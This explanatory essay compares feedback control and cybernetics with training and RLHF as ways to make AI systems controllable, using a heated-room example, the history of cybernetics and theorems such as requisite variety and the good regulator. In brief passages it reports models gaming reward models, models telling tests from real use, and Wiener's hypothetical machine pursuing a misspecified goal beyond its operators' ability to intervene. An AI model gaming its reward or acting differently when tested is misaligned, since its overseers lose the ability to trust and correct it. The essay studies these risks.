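# Feedback control and cybernetics as ways to make AI systems controllable, compared with training

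## What are feedback control and training, and how do they differ as ways to govern a machine?

Feedback control governs a machine by measuring what it does, comparing the measurement with what its operator wants, and using the difference to choose the next action. Thermostats, cruise control, autopilots and the regulators in chemical plants all work this way. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the study of such feedback loops cybernetics in 1948. The abstract of the NeurIPS talk *Feedback Control Perspectives on Learning* credits feedback control with decades of "super-human performance" in fields from aerospace to manufacturing.

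Developers make the AI systems that most people use today differently. They train a large neural network on data, reward the outputs they prefer, test how the result behaves, and release it. Some researchers think the older tradition of feedback control could improve on this. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) survey the attempts so far in *When control meets large language models* and hope for language models "as trustworthy and robust as their electromechanical counterparts". Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what feedback does well and where it fails, and the example of heating a room shows much of both.

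### One room and one heater

Let x(t) be the temperature of a room at step t and u(t) the heat that a heater adds during that step. It is 0 degrees outside, and the room obeys

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t)

so an unheated room loses a tenth of its warmth at every step. Control engineers call the room the *plant*, meaning the system they want to control. The thermometer is the *sensor* and the heater is the *actuator*. Between them sits the *controller*, which takes the reading, compares it with a *set point* of 20 degrees and decides u. The difference, 20 − x, is the *error*. (To keep the arithmetic clean, u can also be negative, which means cooling.)

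The heater could also run without the thermometer. A room at 20 degrees loses 2 units of heat per step, so a heater that always supplies 2 units keeps it at 20. This is *open-loop* control, and it works until something changes. If the temperature outside drops to −5, the room loses an extra half unit per step and cools to 15, and nothing corrects the drop.

*Closed-loop* control feeds the measurement back into the action. The simplest version makes the heat proportional to the error:

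u = K(20 − x)

The number K is the *gain*, which sets how strongly the controller responds to a given error. With K = 0.4 and a room that starts at 0 degrees, the temperature rises to 8, 12, 14, 15, 15.5, and settles at 16. It never reaches 20, because at 20 the error would be zero and the heater would be off. At 16 degrees, the error is 4 degrees, so the heater supplies 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 units of heat, which equals what the room loses at that temperature. Bechhoefer (2005) calls this lasting error "proportional droop" in *Feedback for physicists*, a tutorial for experimenters.

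Feedback makes the room more resistant to disturbance. In the cold snap, the closed-loop room drops by one degree, from 16 to 15, while the open-loop room drops by five, from 20 to 15. Because both end at 15, the final temperatures make the proportional controller look worse than it is. Adding the two rules together, u = 2 + 0.4(20 − x), gives 20 degrees in normal weather and 19 in the cold snap. Bechhoefer recommends this sort of mixture, in which the open-loop part handles changes the designer knows about and feedback handles the rest. However, setting the figure of 2 requires exact knowledge of the room, which designers seldom have.

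Raising the gain K reduces droop, since the lasting error is 2/(0.1 + K), but too high a gain keeps the temperature from settling. At each step, the loop multiplies any deviation from the resting point by 0.9 − K. With K = 0.4, deviations halve. Above K = 0.9, the factor is negative and the room overshoots, too warm on one step and too cold on the next. At K = 1.9, the factor reaches −1 and the swings never die out. At K = 2, a room that starts at 0 degrees goes to 40, then −4, then 44.4, then about −9. *Stability* means that disturbances die out instead of growing, and this loop is stable only for K below 1.9. A proportional controller therefore cannot bring the lasting error down to 1 degree. Without a controller, the room is cold but stable, so the controller causes the swings.

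Delayed readings make this much worse. If each reading arrives one step late, the heater responds to x(t−1) instead of x(t), and the roots of z² − 0.9z + K = 0 determine how deviations change. For gains above about 0.2, these roots are a complex pair of size √K, so deviations shrink only while K is below 1. The limit on the gain therefore falls from 1.9 to 1, and the smallest lasting error rises to about 1.8 degrees. A gain of 1.5, which was safe with fresh readings, now makes the swings grow by some 22 percent per step, because the heater keeps warming a room that has already warmed up. Bechhoefer argues that almost any physical system has lags of this kind and that they end up limiting the gain. One remedy is to put the thermometer close to the heater, but it should also be close to whatever the experimenter cares about, which may be somewhere else.

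### The past and the trend

The controller can remove the droop by keeping a running total of past errors and adding heat in proportion to it. If the room is resting at 16 degrees and the controller adds this *integral* term with a gain of 0.1, each step spent 4 degrees too cold adds another 0.4 units of heat. The room reaches 20 after ten steps, overshoots by about 0.2 degrees and settles at 20, with the integral term supplying all 2 units. If the cold snap comes, the total rises until the term supplies 2.5 units, without anyone having to recalculate the heat needed.

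*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020), a standard textbook, gives a short proof that this works in general. If the heat and the error both settle to constant values, the running total must have stopped changing, and it can stop changing only if the error is zero. The proof holds even if the plant is nonlinear or its behaviour changes over time, but it assumes that the heat and the error settle. Too much integral gain prevents them from settling. In this room, with K = 0.4, the integral gain has to stay below 0.5.

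A third term responds to the trend. The *derivative* term adds heat in proportion to how much the error has grown since the last step. If somebody opens a window and the room falls from 20 to 19 degrees, the proportional term adds 0.4 units. A derivative term with a gain of 0.3 adds another 0.3 immediately, on the presumption that the fall will continue. As the room recovers, the same term turns negative and acts as a brake. All three together make a *PID controller*:

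u(t) = K_P·e(t) + K_I·(sum of past errors) + K_D·(e(t) − e(t−1))

where e is the error. In this particular room the derivative term is not worth much. With only the proportional term beside it, stability requires K_P + 2K_D to stay below 1.9, so derivative action uses up room for gain. It does not rescue the delayed version either, since the trend it works from is as stale as the reading. It earns its place in plants with more inertia. Åström and Murray simulate a plant made of three identical lags in a row, where a controller with strong proportional and integral terms oscillates, and increasing the derivative gain damps the oscillation.

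Sensor noise is the other difficulty with derivative control, because a jittery thermometer shows sudden changes that aren't real. Bechhoefer says many experimenters try derivative control, find that it makes things noisier and give up, which he considers a shame. Most industrial controllers also leave out the derivative term, so they typically have two adjustable numbers. In a survey that Åström and Murray cite, covering more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, 94.4 percent of controllers used only the proportional and integral terms, 3.7 percent used all three, and 1.9 percent used something more advanced.

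### What the heater can reach and the thermometer can reveal

Two more terms describe the plant itself, regardless of its controller. A plant is *controllable* if some sequence of actions can take it from any state to any other in finite time. It is *observable* if its internal state can be worked out from its sensor readings. A single room with a heater and a thermometer is both. Suppose we add a neighbouring room with no heater or thermometer, separated from the first by a perfectly insulating wall. The heater can't affect the second room's temperature, and the thermometer readings carry no information about it, so the two-room system is neither controllable nor observable.

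If the wall lets even a little heat through, the pair of rooms becomes both controllable and observable. Two well-chosen bursts of heating or cooling can bring the rooms to any pair of temperatures, and you can work out the second room's temperature from two successive readings in the first and a model of the leak.

"Controllable" in the technical sense means only that a path to each state exists, whether or not a real heater could follow it. One heater can bring the two rooms to any pair of temperatures for a moment, but it cannot hold them at most of those pairs. If the leak is very small, the bursts of heat would also have to be enormous. Even in the single room, going from 0 to 20 degrees in one step takes 20 units of heat, ten times what it takes to stay at 20.

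### The training route

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers refine language models, also begins with a thermostat, but this one has to learn when to heat. It reads the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a point whenever the room is within 2 degrees of 70°F. At first it switches at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, a learning algorithm shifts the thermostat's rule for switching towards the choices that earned points, until the thermostat heats when the room is cold and stops when the room is warm. A rule that turns observations into actions is called a *policy*.

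The learned thermostat still runs in a closed loop, since it reads the temperature at every step, but its rule came from training instead of a designer. The designer of the proportional controller needed the figure 0.9, or a decent estimate of it, and could calculate the 16 degrees and the limit of 1.9 before switching anything on. The learned thermostat needed a score and many trials in which it heated the room badly, and its makers find out what it does mainly by running it.

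Training a large language model adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next fragment of text across billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the prediction is off. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by over 100 experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A pretrained model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. When Lambert gives one the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush and then moves on to the governor of Florida, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

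*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is one of the methods that turn this into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of questions and answers. People then compare alternative answers, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. Finally the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights to maximise

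average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a statistical measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved, and β sets how much that movement costs. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a model that chases the score too hard gets better at scoring than at answering. For mathematics and code, developers can often reward a correct answer directly.

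Developers alternate this training with behavioural tests until the results meet their specification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. It also notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

Training adjusts a model's weights, mostly before release, based on scored samples and test results. The weights normally stay fixed during a conversation. Unlike training, the room's controller leaves its gains fixed and changes the heat at every step, based on what the room did a moment ago. Developers also collect user feedback after release and use it to update their models, which creates a feedback loop, but a far slower one.

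Control theorists describe training both as a feedback loop and as open-loop control. Nosrati and colleagues treat RLHF as a control loop, with the model as the plant, human feedback as the signal and the learning algorithm as the controller. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, call training "an open-loop control design problem". They treat the network's layers as successive moments and its weights as the control inputs, which training fixes in advance for every input the network receives. Both descriptions are right, because the learning algorithm corrects errors during training but the weights it produces no longer respond to errors afterwards.

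Feedback control and training both rely on a measurement, and someone still has to make sure it measures the right thing. If the thermometer reads 3 degrees too high, the integral term will bring the reading to exactly 20 and hold the room at 17. A flawed reward model causes much the same problem in training.

### Three claims and how they could fail

Advocates of feedback designs say these systems are more interpretable, more efficient and more controllable than systems whose behaviour comes from training alone. These are separate claims, and each needs to be defined specifically enough that it could be proved false.

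A design is *interpretable* if someone who has read its specification, but not watched it run, can predict what it will do in a new situation and can name the faulty part when the prediction fails. The heated room is interpretable because 0.9 and 0.4 are enough to predict 16 degrees. A design is not interpretable if predicting its behavior still requires experiments. This may be true of a simple two-line controller acting on a language model, whose billions of weights are hard to read.

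A design is *efficient* if it performs as well as a trained alternative on the same task while using fewer resources in total. These resources include data, computing, the hours engineers spend building the model and the sensor, and the controller's calculations at each step in use. If the savings in training are offset by extra engineering time or slower operation, the design is not efficient.

When *controllable* is a claim about safety, it has to mean more than the technical property. An operator should be able to choose a set point and have the system reach it within a stated error and time, and stay there under a stated range of disturbances, without its behaviour outside the loop getting worse.

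Feedback control and training can be combined, because a trained network can fill almost any role in a feedback loop. It can be the plant (the system being controlled), as when a controller steers a language model's output. It can also be the controller, as in Lambert's thermostat, or the sensor, as when a reward model turns a passage of text into a number. Industrial control already works in layers, with advanced controllers sending set points to PID loops that deal directly with the sensors and actuators. A trained network could choose the set points for a simple loop with two adjustable numbers to follow.

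## Where did cybernetics come from, and why did AI research leave it behind?

Cybernetics grew out of wartime work on shooting down aircraft. A shell takes several seconds to reach a bomber, so a gunner who aims at the bomber's present position will miss. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a predictor that would use tracking data to forecast where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. The device seems to have done worse in a comparison than simpler methods by the engineer Hendrik Bode, according to KubeDojo's *The Cybernetics Movement*, an unsigned online history. But Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the work led to a short essay that was central to the founding of the field.

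### Purpose as error correction

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to make "purpose" a respectable scientific word again. Scientists distrusted it because explaining an action by its goal seemed to let a later event cause an earlier one. They defined purposeful behaviour, in the strict sense, as behaviour controlled by the object's error relative to its goal. This error exists when the object acts, so the explanation doesn't require a future event to cause a present one.

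A torpedo that seeks its target qualifies because signals from the target steer it, but a clock doesn't because it has no final condition that it moves towards. A snake's strike at a frog is probably too fast for the snake to correct by sight on the way, so it is open-loop. A thermostat qualifies as easily as a cat chasing a mouse, so some readers will find the criterion too broad.

The essay also describes how feedback can go wrong. A machine that steers towards a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal to turn back, overshoot further the other way, and miss. (The heated room did much the same with a gain of 2.) Some patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, look normal at rest. But when they lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it approaches the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth, a physiologist, and his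 two co-authors suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in movement. This was an analogy, not an experimental result, but it shows the project's ambition to use one theory for nerves and machines.

From 1946 the Macy Foundation held meetings on that ambition. The American Society for Cybernetics lists the first, held in New York that March, as "Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems". The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired it, and the core group included Wiener, the mathematician John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. McCulloch and another member, Walter Pitts, had already described networks of idealised neurons that could compute logical functions. Today's neural networks descend from these, so feedback control and the training of neural networks, which people now contrast, both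 come partly from cybernetics.

Wiener took the name "cybernetics" from the Greek word for a steersman. *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948) describes its subject as "control and communication in the animal and the machine". Communication is part of the subject because a feedback loop depends more on information than on energy. For example, a thermometer's signal carries almost no power compared with the heater it controls.

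### The homeostat

The torpedo's designers connected its sensor to its rudder the right way round. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, wanted to know how a machine could find the right connections on its own. His standard example was a kitten, which may walk almost into a fire the first time it meets one and later learns to sit at a comfortable distance. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) presents the *homeostat*, a machine that does something similar.

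It had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet whose angle from its central position had to stay within limits. A wire on the magnet dipped into a trough of water with a voltage across it, so the unit put out a current roughly proportional to the angle. This current ran through coils in the other three units and pushed their magnets. Their movements then changed the currents flowing back to the first unit.

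Each connection had one setting for the fraction of the current that got through and another for the current's direction. Under some combinations of settings, a magnet pushed aside returned to the centre, while under others each push led to a bigger one and the magnets moved further and further from the centre.

Ashby designed the machine to select its own settings. Each unit had a stepping switch with 25 positions, whose values Ashby took from a table of random numbers. When a unit's magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and the switch moved to its next position. The switch kept moving every two or three seconds until the magnet came back. The four switches together had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

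In one test Ashby connected a single unit to itself and then reversed the connection, so that every correction pushed the magnet the wrong way. The magnet's deviation grew until the switch stepped to a new setting, which happened to work. After a second reversal, three settings failed before a fourth held. Ashby also tied two of the magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication no one had thought of while building the machine. The homeostat found settings that were stable with the fibre in place, and became unstable when he removed it.

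Ashby called this property *ultrastability*. A stable system returns to rest after a disturbance. An ultrastable system also changes its own settings whenever its main variables leave their limits, and stops once the variables stay within them. For example, if a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot to the ailerons backwards, it will respond to a small roll by increasing the roll until the plane crashes. An ultrastable autopilot would increase the roll only until it reached the limit, and would then try other settings.

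The heated room can also be made ultrastable. Suppose someone connects the heater backwards, so it cools when the controller calls for heat. With a gain of 0.4, a room at 16 degrees falls to 12.8, then 8.6, then 3.2. An ultrastable controller would draw a new gain at random whenever the temperature went below 12 or above 28. A gain of −0.4 would cancel the faulty connection and restore the original behaviour. But a gain of −0.2 could also end the search, leaving the room at 13.3 degrees, because the controller tests only whether the temperature is within the limits. Ashby's answer to such problems was that poor settings tend not to last. In this room, the earlier cold snap would lower the temperature to 11.7 degrees and restart the search.

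Ultrastability saves the designer a great deal of work. By Ashby's count, an ordinary linear system with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correctly adjusted parameters, while an ultrastable one needs about six items of specification. However, it also makes the machine somewhat harder to interpret. Someone who had read the homeostat's design could predict that the magnets would end up inside their limits, but not which settings would keep them there. Advocates who call cybernetic machines transparent are thinking more of the thermostat than of the homeostat.

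### Why the search becomes too slow

Suppose that each variable has a probability p of becoming stable in any given second, and that all N variables must become stable at the same moment. The average wait is then

1/p^N seconds

With p = 1/2, four variables take 16 seconds. A thousand take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries, which is too long for any increase in speed to make up for.

The wait is so long because the variables must all succeed at once, and the search doesn't keep partial successes. If the variables could settle one after another, each keeping its setting while the next one searched, a thousand of them would need N/p = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. (Ashby's book prints 8 minutes, which does not follow from its own formula.) If all thousand searched independently at the same time, they would need only seconds. Ashby therefore concluded that a large adaptive system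 must consist of parts that are partly independent of each other. But parts with no connection at all can't coordinate, so he spent much of the rest of the book looking for something in between. Modern training instead avoids the problem by calculating which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, information the homeostat didn't have.

The homeostat had two other weaknesses that matter for safety. It kept no memory, so after adapting to a second environment it had to start again when the first one returned. It also learned only by letting a variable reach its limit, which works only if the system can survive reaching it. Ashby imagined a hidden relay that would release a powerful spring if the magnets passed through a certain position. The homeostat would do nothing to avoid that position, and Ashby called its method "essentially useless" in environments like this.

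Around the same time, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled robots called tortoises. Each had a light sensor, a touch sensor and a circuit with two valves. A tortoise steered towards moderate light, turned away from bright light, and pushed its way round obstacles. When its battery ran low, bright light stopped repelling it, and it drove into a lit hutch to recharge. Observers found this very like animal behaviour, although the circuit diagram fits on one page. Unlike the homeostat, the tortoises did not search for their own connections.

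### Dartmouth and the name

In the summer of 1956, the mathematician John McCarthy brought a small group to Dartmouth College for a research project on "artificial intelligence". The proposal, quoted in Mitchell's *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, was to make machines "use language, form abstractions and concepts", solve problems reserved for humans, and improve themselves. Many accounts treat the project as the birth of AI, and a popular story holds that McCarthy picked the name to shut cybernetics out. Cyborg Anthropology's *History of the Term AI* describes the name as a way to hold a conference on computing and keep Wiener away. *What's in a name?* (2024) gives a milder version, in which McCarthy feared that Wiener would dominate a meeting with "cybernetics" in its title.

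In *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1989) writes that escaping the association with cybernetics was "one of the reasons" for the name "artificial intelligence". To him, cybernetics' "concentration on analog feedback seemed misguided", and he did not want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

But McCarthy wrote this more than thirty years after the event, and gave another explanation at about the same time. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he recalled that he and the information theorist Claude Shannon had been collecting papers for a volume that Shannon wanted to give a modest title, *Automata Studies*. Many of the papers struck McCarthy as pedestrian, so he chose a name for the summer project that stated the goal openly, to "nail the flag to the mast". He does not mention cybernetics or Wiener in this account. Both explanations could be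 true, and McCarthy warned that his 1987 recollections did not draw on documents or interviews.

The surviving notes from the Dartmouth summer are evidence against the idea that cybernetics was entirely excluded. Ray Solomonoff, one of the participants, kept a record of certain days, and the index to those papers, *Directory of Box A*, lists Ashby under July 23 and Bigelow under August 15. Bigelow had built the predictor with Wiener and co-written the 1943 essay. The historian Ronald Kline, whose article on Dartmouth draws on unpublished archives, calls the relationships between cybernetics, automata studies and AI in the 1950s "complex" in the abstract. Pickering describes cybernetics as flourishing into the 1960s. McCarthy probably did want distance from Wiener, but his choice of name for the new field is a weak explanation for why the two fields grew apart.

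### Programs instead of circuits

A disagreement about method explains more of why AI research left cybernetics behind. In his 1989 review, McCarthy describes the key idea of the Dartmouth meeting as programming computers instead of building machines. Alan Turing had made this point in 1950, but in McCarthy's view Wiener, Ashby and, surprisingly, von Neumann did not think in those terms. Getting new behaviour from Ashby's homeostat required changing its circuits, while a digital computer needed only a new program.

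Programs also suited the problems that the new field chose. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to Dartmouth with results from the Logic Theory Machine, a program they had written with Cliff Shaw that proved theorems by manipulating symbols according to rules. It is hard to see what a thermostat-like controller would measure in a half-finished proof, which has no obvious equivalent of "4 degrees too cold". The symbolic approach then dominated AI research for decades, though it kept something of the older idea of feedback. Newell and Simon's next major program, the General Problem Solver, compared its current state with the goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference.

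Money then helped AI grow. Around 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued that the US military was building large command systems without supporting the science behind them. ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, offered him an office and a budget, which paid for AI research among other subjects. McCarthy thought progress would have been much slower if AI researchers had needed to persuade committees of physicists and biologists. This funding is not evidence that anyone took money away from cybernetics.

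Feedback theory, meanwhile, was already established in engineering. Adolf Hurwitz had published a mathematical test for stability in 1895 and Harry Nyquist another in 1932, and Ashby noted that designers of circuits and servomechanisms used Nyquist's widely. Around 1960 Rudolf Kalman gave control engineers the concepts of controllability and observability. Control engineering didn't need a theory of the mind and developed without one, but cybernetics lost its claim that the mathematics of regulators was also the mathematics of intelligence.

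That loss may not have been permanent. In a 2018 essay quoted in *On AI vs/as cybernetics*, the machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan points out that Wiener's vision included statistics and pattern recognition as well as control theory, while McCarthy's emphasised logic. Jordan concludes that Wiener's agenda now dominates the field, under McCarthy's term "artificial intelligence". If he is right, AI research has returned to the part of cybernetics concerned with learning but left most of the work on control to engineers.

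### Wiener's warning

Wiener was also thinking about learning machines by the end of the 1950s. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, takes its main example from IBM's checkers programs. The simplest such program scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces. A learning version reviews past games and changes the weights to those that best match the winning games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer. Arthur Samuel of IBM had presented work on learning in checkers at Dartmouth, so Wiener's evidence came from the new field of AI, not from cybernetics.

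Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand everything such a machine does, but they may understand it too late. "Human action is a feedback action", Wiener wrote, and it needs information as well as the power to act. Patients with locomotor ataxia can have healthy muscles and still be unable to stand, because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. Similarly, an operator who has an off switch but doesn't know in time what the machine is doing has an actuator but no sensor. In the heated room, a delay of one step cut the largest safe gain from 1.9 to 1. Wiener was worried about delays longer than the whole task, and no choice of gain helps with those.

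If people can't intervene in time, the outcome depends on the purpose they gave the machine at the start. Wiener's example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might score a victory that destroyed the country. A reward model carries the same kind of risk. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt should be sure they have given it the purpose they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

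The article gives no method for checking this, and it was written when the best chess programs played like respectable amateurs. But Wiener's argument doesn't depend on the machine being brilliant. In another example, a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises production. The owner learns six months too late that the factory should have stopped, and goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles that nobody will buy.

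## What do the theorems of cybernetics say a controller must have?

Wiener's factory owner went bankrupt because he learned about the unsold bottles too late. A controller may need more than timely information, and between 1956 and 1976 cyberneticians and control engineers proved several results about what it needs, whatever it is made of. Two of these results are now known mostly through slogans that overstate what was proved: a controller must be as varied as the thing it controls, and it must contain a model of that thing.

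### Requisite variety

Ashby, who built the homeostat, set out the *law of requisite variety* in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He treated regulation as a game in which a disturbance moves first, the regulator responds, and a fixed table gives the outcome for each pair of moves. Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities *variety*. The regulator's function is to keep the variety of outcomes small.

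The heated room is an example of this game. If the outside temperature is T and the heater supplies a constant u units per step, the room settles at T + 10u degrees. Suppose there are eight possible outside temperatures, the whole-degree values from −7 to 0, and the heater has only two settings, 2 and 2.4 units. The lower setting leaves the room 20 degrees warmer than outdoors and the higher one 24 degrees warmer. The best plan uses the higher setting at the four coldest temperatures and the lower one otherwise. The room then ends up at 17, 18, 19 or 20 degrees, so the eight disturbances lead to only four outcomes.

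No cleverer plan can get below four. Two settings have to cover eight kinds of weather, so at least one of them covers four or more, and under any one setting, four kinds of weather give four different temperatures. By the same reasoning, D disturbances met by R responses leave at least D/R outcomes. If we measure variety in bits, by taking logarithms to base 2, this becomes

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

where the three terms are the varieties of the outcomes, the disturbances and the responses. Here, 3 bits minus 1 bit leaves 2 bits. Four well-spaced settings could hold the room to two temperatures, and eight could hold it to exactly 20 degrees. Since the law is a fact about tables, Ashby noted, no new device can overturn it. But it gives only a minimum, and eight badly chosen settings will do worse.

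The responses must also depend on the disturbance. Ashby proved a second version using Claude Shannon's *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable something is:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H_D(R) − H(R)

E is the outcome, and H_D(R) is how unpredictable the response remains to someone who knows the disturbance. A heater that jumps at random between eight settings has 3 bits of variety, but H_D(R) is also 3 bits, so the two terms cancel and the heater removes none of the disturbance's variety. More options give a controller more control only if it also has the information to choose between them.

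The proof assumes that no single response gives two disturbances the same outcome. If one response can give the same outcome for as many as k disturbances, the limit drops to

V_O ≥ V_D − log k − V_R

Suppose better insulation makes the room settle at the same temperature whether it is −7 or −6 outside, and likewise for the other neighbouring pairs. Then k is 2, and two settings could leave as few as two outcomes instead of four. Principia Cybernetica Web's online reference article *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this passive absorption "buffering". It rejects the popular version of the law, that a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances. A bacterium, for example, can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

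### The good regulator

The second slogan comes from the title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They thought the result would reassure engineers who were modeling airport traffic and worried that the effort was wasted. They also thought neuroscientists could use it to decide what to look for, since a brain that regulates its owner's survival would have to model its surroundings.

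In their set-up, the system is in some state, the regulator responds, and the state and response together determine the outcome. A regulator is best if its outcomes have the lowest possible entropy. Suppose a regulator faces the same state twice and responds in a way that leads to outcome A the first time and outcome B the second. Shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy, so this regulator was not the best. A best regulator must therefore get the same outcome every time the system is in a given state. It might still alternate between two responses that lead to the same outcome, but a simpler regulator would use only one of them. The simplest of the best regulators thus has one response for each state, which means its response is a *function* of the system's state.

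Conant and Ashby proved that the regulator is a model only in this sense. They conceded that other optimal regulators are not models, though they called those "unnecessarily complex". John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, suggests in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the paper may have the "most misleading title and summary" of any in mathematics. A regulator that copied its input to its output would count as a model. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, which real controllers rarely do. Low entropy is also an odd definition of success, because a heater that held the room at exactly 40 degrees in all weather would count as perfect.

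Conant and Ashby called feedback, or control by error, "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because something must go wrong before the controller can respond. A centre in a cow's brain triggers heating when the blood cools, but sensors in the skin can trigger it before the blood cools. Bechhoefer's mixture of open-loop and closed-loop control uses the same idea. However, a controller can respond early only to the causes it measures, so it still needs feedback for the rest.

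### Two repairs

Wentworth repaired the theorem in steps. He considered a regulator that sees only some evidence about the system and aims for the highest average score on some measure of success instead of the lowest entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then responds in the same way to any two pieces of evidence that imply the same probabilities for the system's state. It behaves *as if* it worked out those probabilities and then discarded the evidence. Alfred Harwood proved the matching result for entropy in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), and stressed that all these theorems relate a regulator's inputs to its outputs without specifying its internal structure.

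To show what internal structure a controller needs, Wentworth added a memory. It works like a note that a caretaker leaves for a colleague after reading a detailed weather report in the evening. If the colleague's only job is to set the heater, the note needs only the word "high". But if the colleague will learn in the morning whether to heat the room, grit the steps or cancel a picnic, the note must contain the information needed for any of these jobs. Wentworth proved that if the possible jobs are varied enough, the shortest note that always allows the best decision is equivalent to the full set of probabilities for the weather. "Varied enough" means that for any two different sets of probabilities, at least one job has a different best action.

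Such a note can reasonably be called a model. The proof requires optimal decisions, information that arrives in stages, a rich enough set of later tasks, and a memory that is as small as possible. A large neural network is not exactly optimal, and there is little reason to expect it to use the smallest possible memory, so the theorem makes an internal model plausible in such a network but does not guarantee one.

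*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) calls a controller a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable combined states of controller and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. Each internal state of the controller appears in this set alongside certain states of the environment, which an observer can treat as the ones the controller "believes" possible. Because the pair never leaves the set, these beliefs never turn out false. They also change after each action and sensor reading as those of a careful reasoner would, though it may forget some of what it knew. Every good regulator therefore has a model in this sense, whether or not it is optimal or simple.

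However, the model may be trivial. A doorstop regulates a door, but it has only one internal state, so an observer can attribute only one belief to it, and that belief never changes, unlike a detective's beliefs, which narrow with every clue. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject the advice that Conant and Ashby drew from their theorem, that designers should always start by building a model. They also argue that the beliefs depend partly on the observer, and that another observer could interpret the same machine differently.

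### The internal model principle

In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the *internal model principle*, which uses "model" in a narrower sense. It applies to controllers that must bring the error all the way to zero, even if the designer's figures for the plant are slightly wrong. In linear systems, such a controller must contain a part that can generate the same pattern over time as the disturbance.

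The reason is that once the error reaches zero, the feedback controller receives only zeros but must keep sending out the signal that cancels the disturbance, so it has to produce that signal without further input. For a constant disturbance, such as a cold spell, the controller needs something that can hold a constant value, and the integral term's running total does this.

A controller with a single running total of the error (the integral term) leaves the room too cold if the weather keeps getting colder. If the outside temperature falls by 1 degree at every step, the room needs another 0.1 units of heat each time, but the integral term grows only when there is an error. With an integral gain of 0.1, the room stays 1 degree too cold while the outside temperature keeps falling. A second running total, which adds up the first, can remove this error. If the weather follows a daily cycle,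 the controller needs a part that oscillates once a day.

The controller in these examples has a model of the weather but not of the room, since the figure of 0.9 appears nowhere in it. The principle also depends on the assumption that the designer may be slightly wrong about the room. A designer who knew the room exactly could replace the running total with a fixed 2 units of heat alongside the feedback. The principle does not help with disturbances that have no pattern, such as people opening windows at random, because the controller has nothing regular to reproduce.

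### Does a thermostat have a model?

Many people who work with simple controllers think it is a mistake to claim that a controller needs a model. A commenter on Harwood's article objects that a thermostat regulates a room "without modelling or learning anything", and that the good regulator theorem doesn't apply to it. Harwood replies that the theorem is a toy model, of interest for understanding agents with goals but probably useless for building thermostats.

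A further argument against requiring a model is that some simple controllers work without containing one. A proportional controller heating a room doesn't detect the sun coming through the window or predict that the room will warm up, and it would keep responding to the temperature in the same way if someone unplugged the heater. A model should have parts that relate to each other as the corresponding parts of the world do, and a single gain has no such parts. The designer used a model to choose the gain, but the controller doesn't contain that model.

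One reply is that the gain itself contains some of the designer's knowledge. For certain linear problems with random noise, a simple linear rule produces exactly the same outputs as a controller that reasons explicitly about every probability, so the rule can be seen as having that reasoning built in. A weaker reply is that the thermometer reading is a very small model of the room because it carries information about the room. This definition of "model" is too broad, since a thermometer hanging on the wall has the same model and controls nothing.

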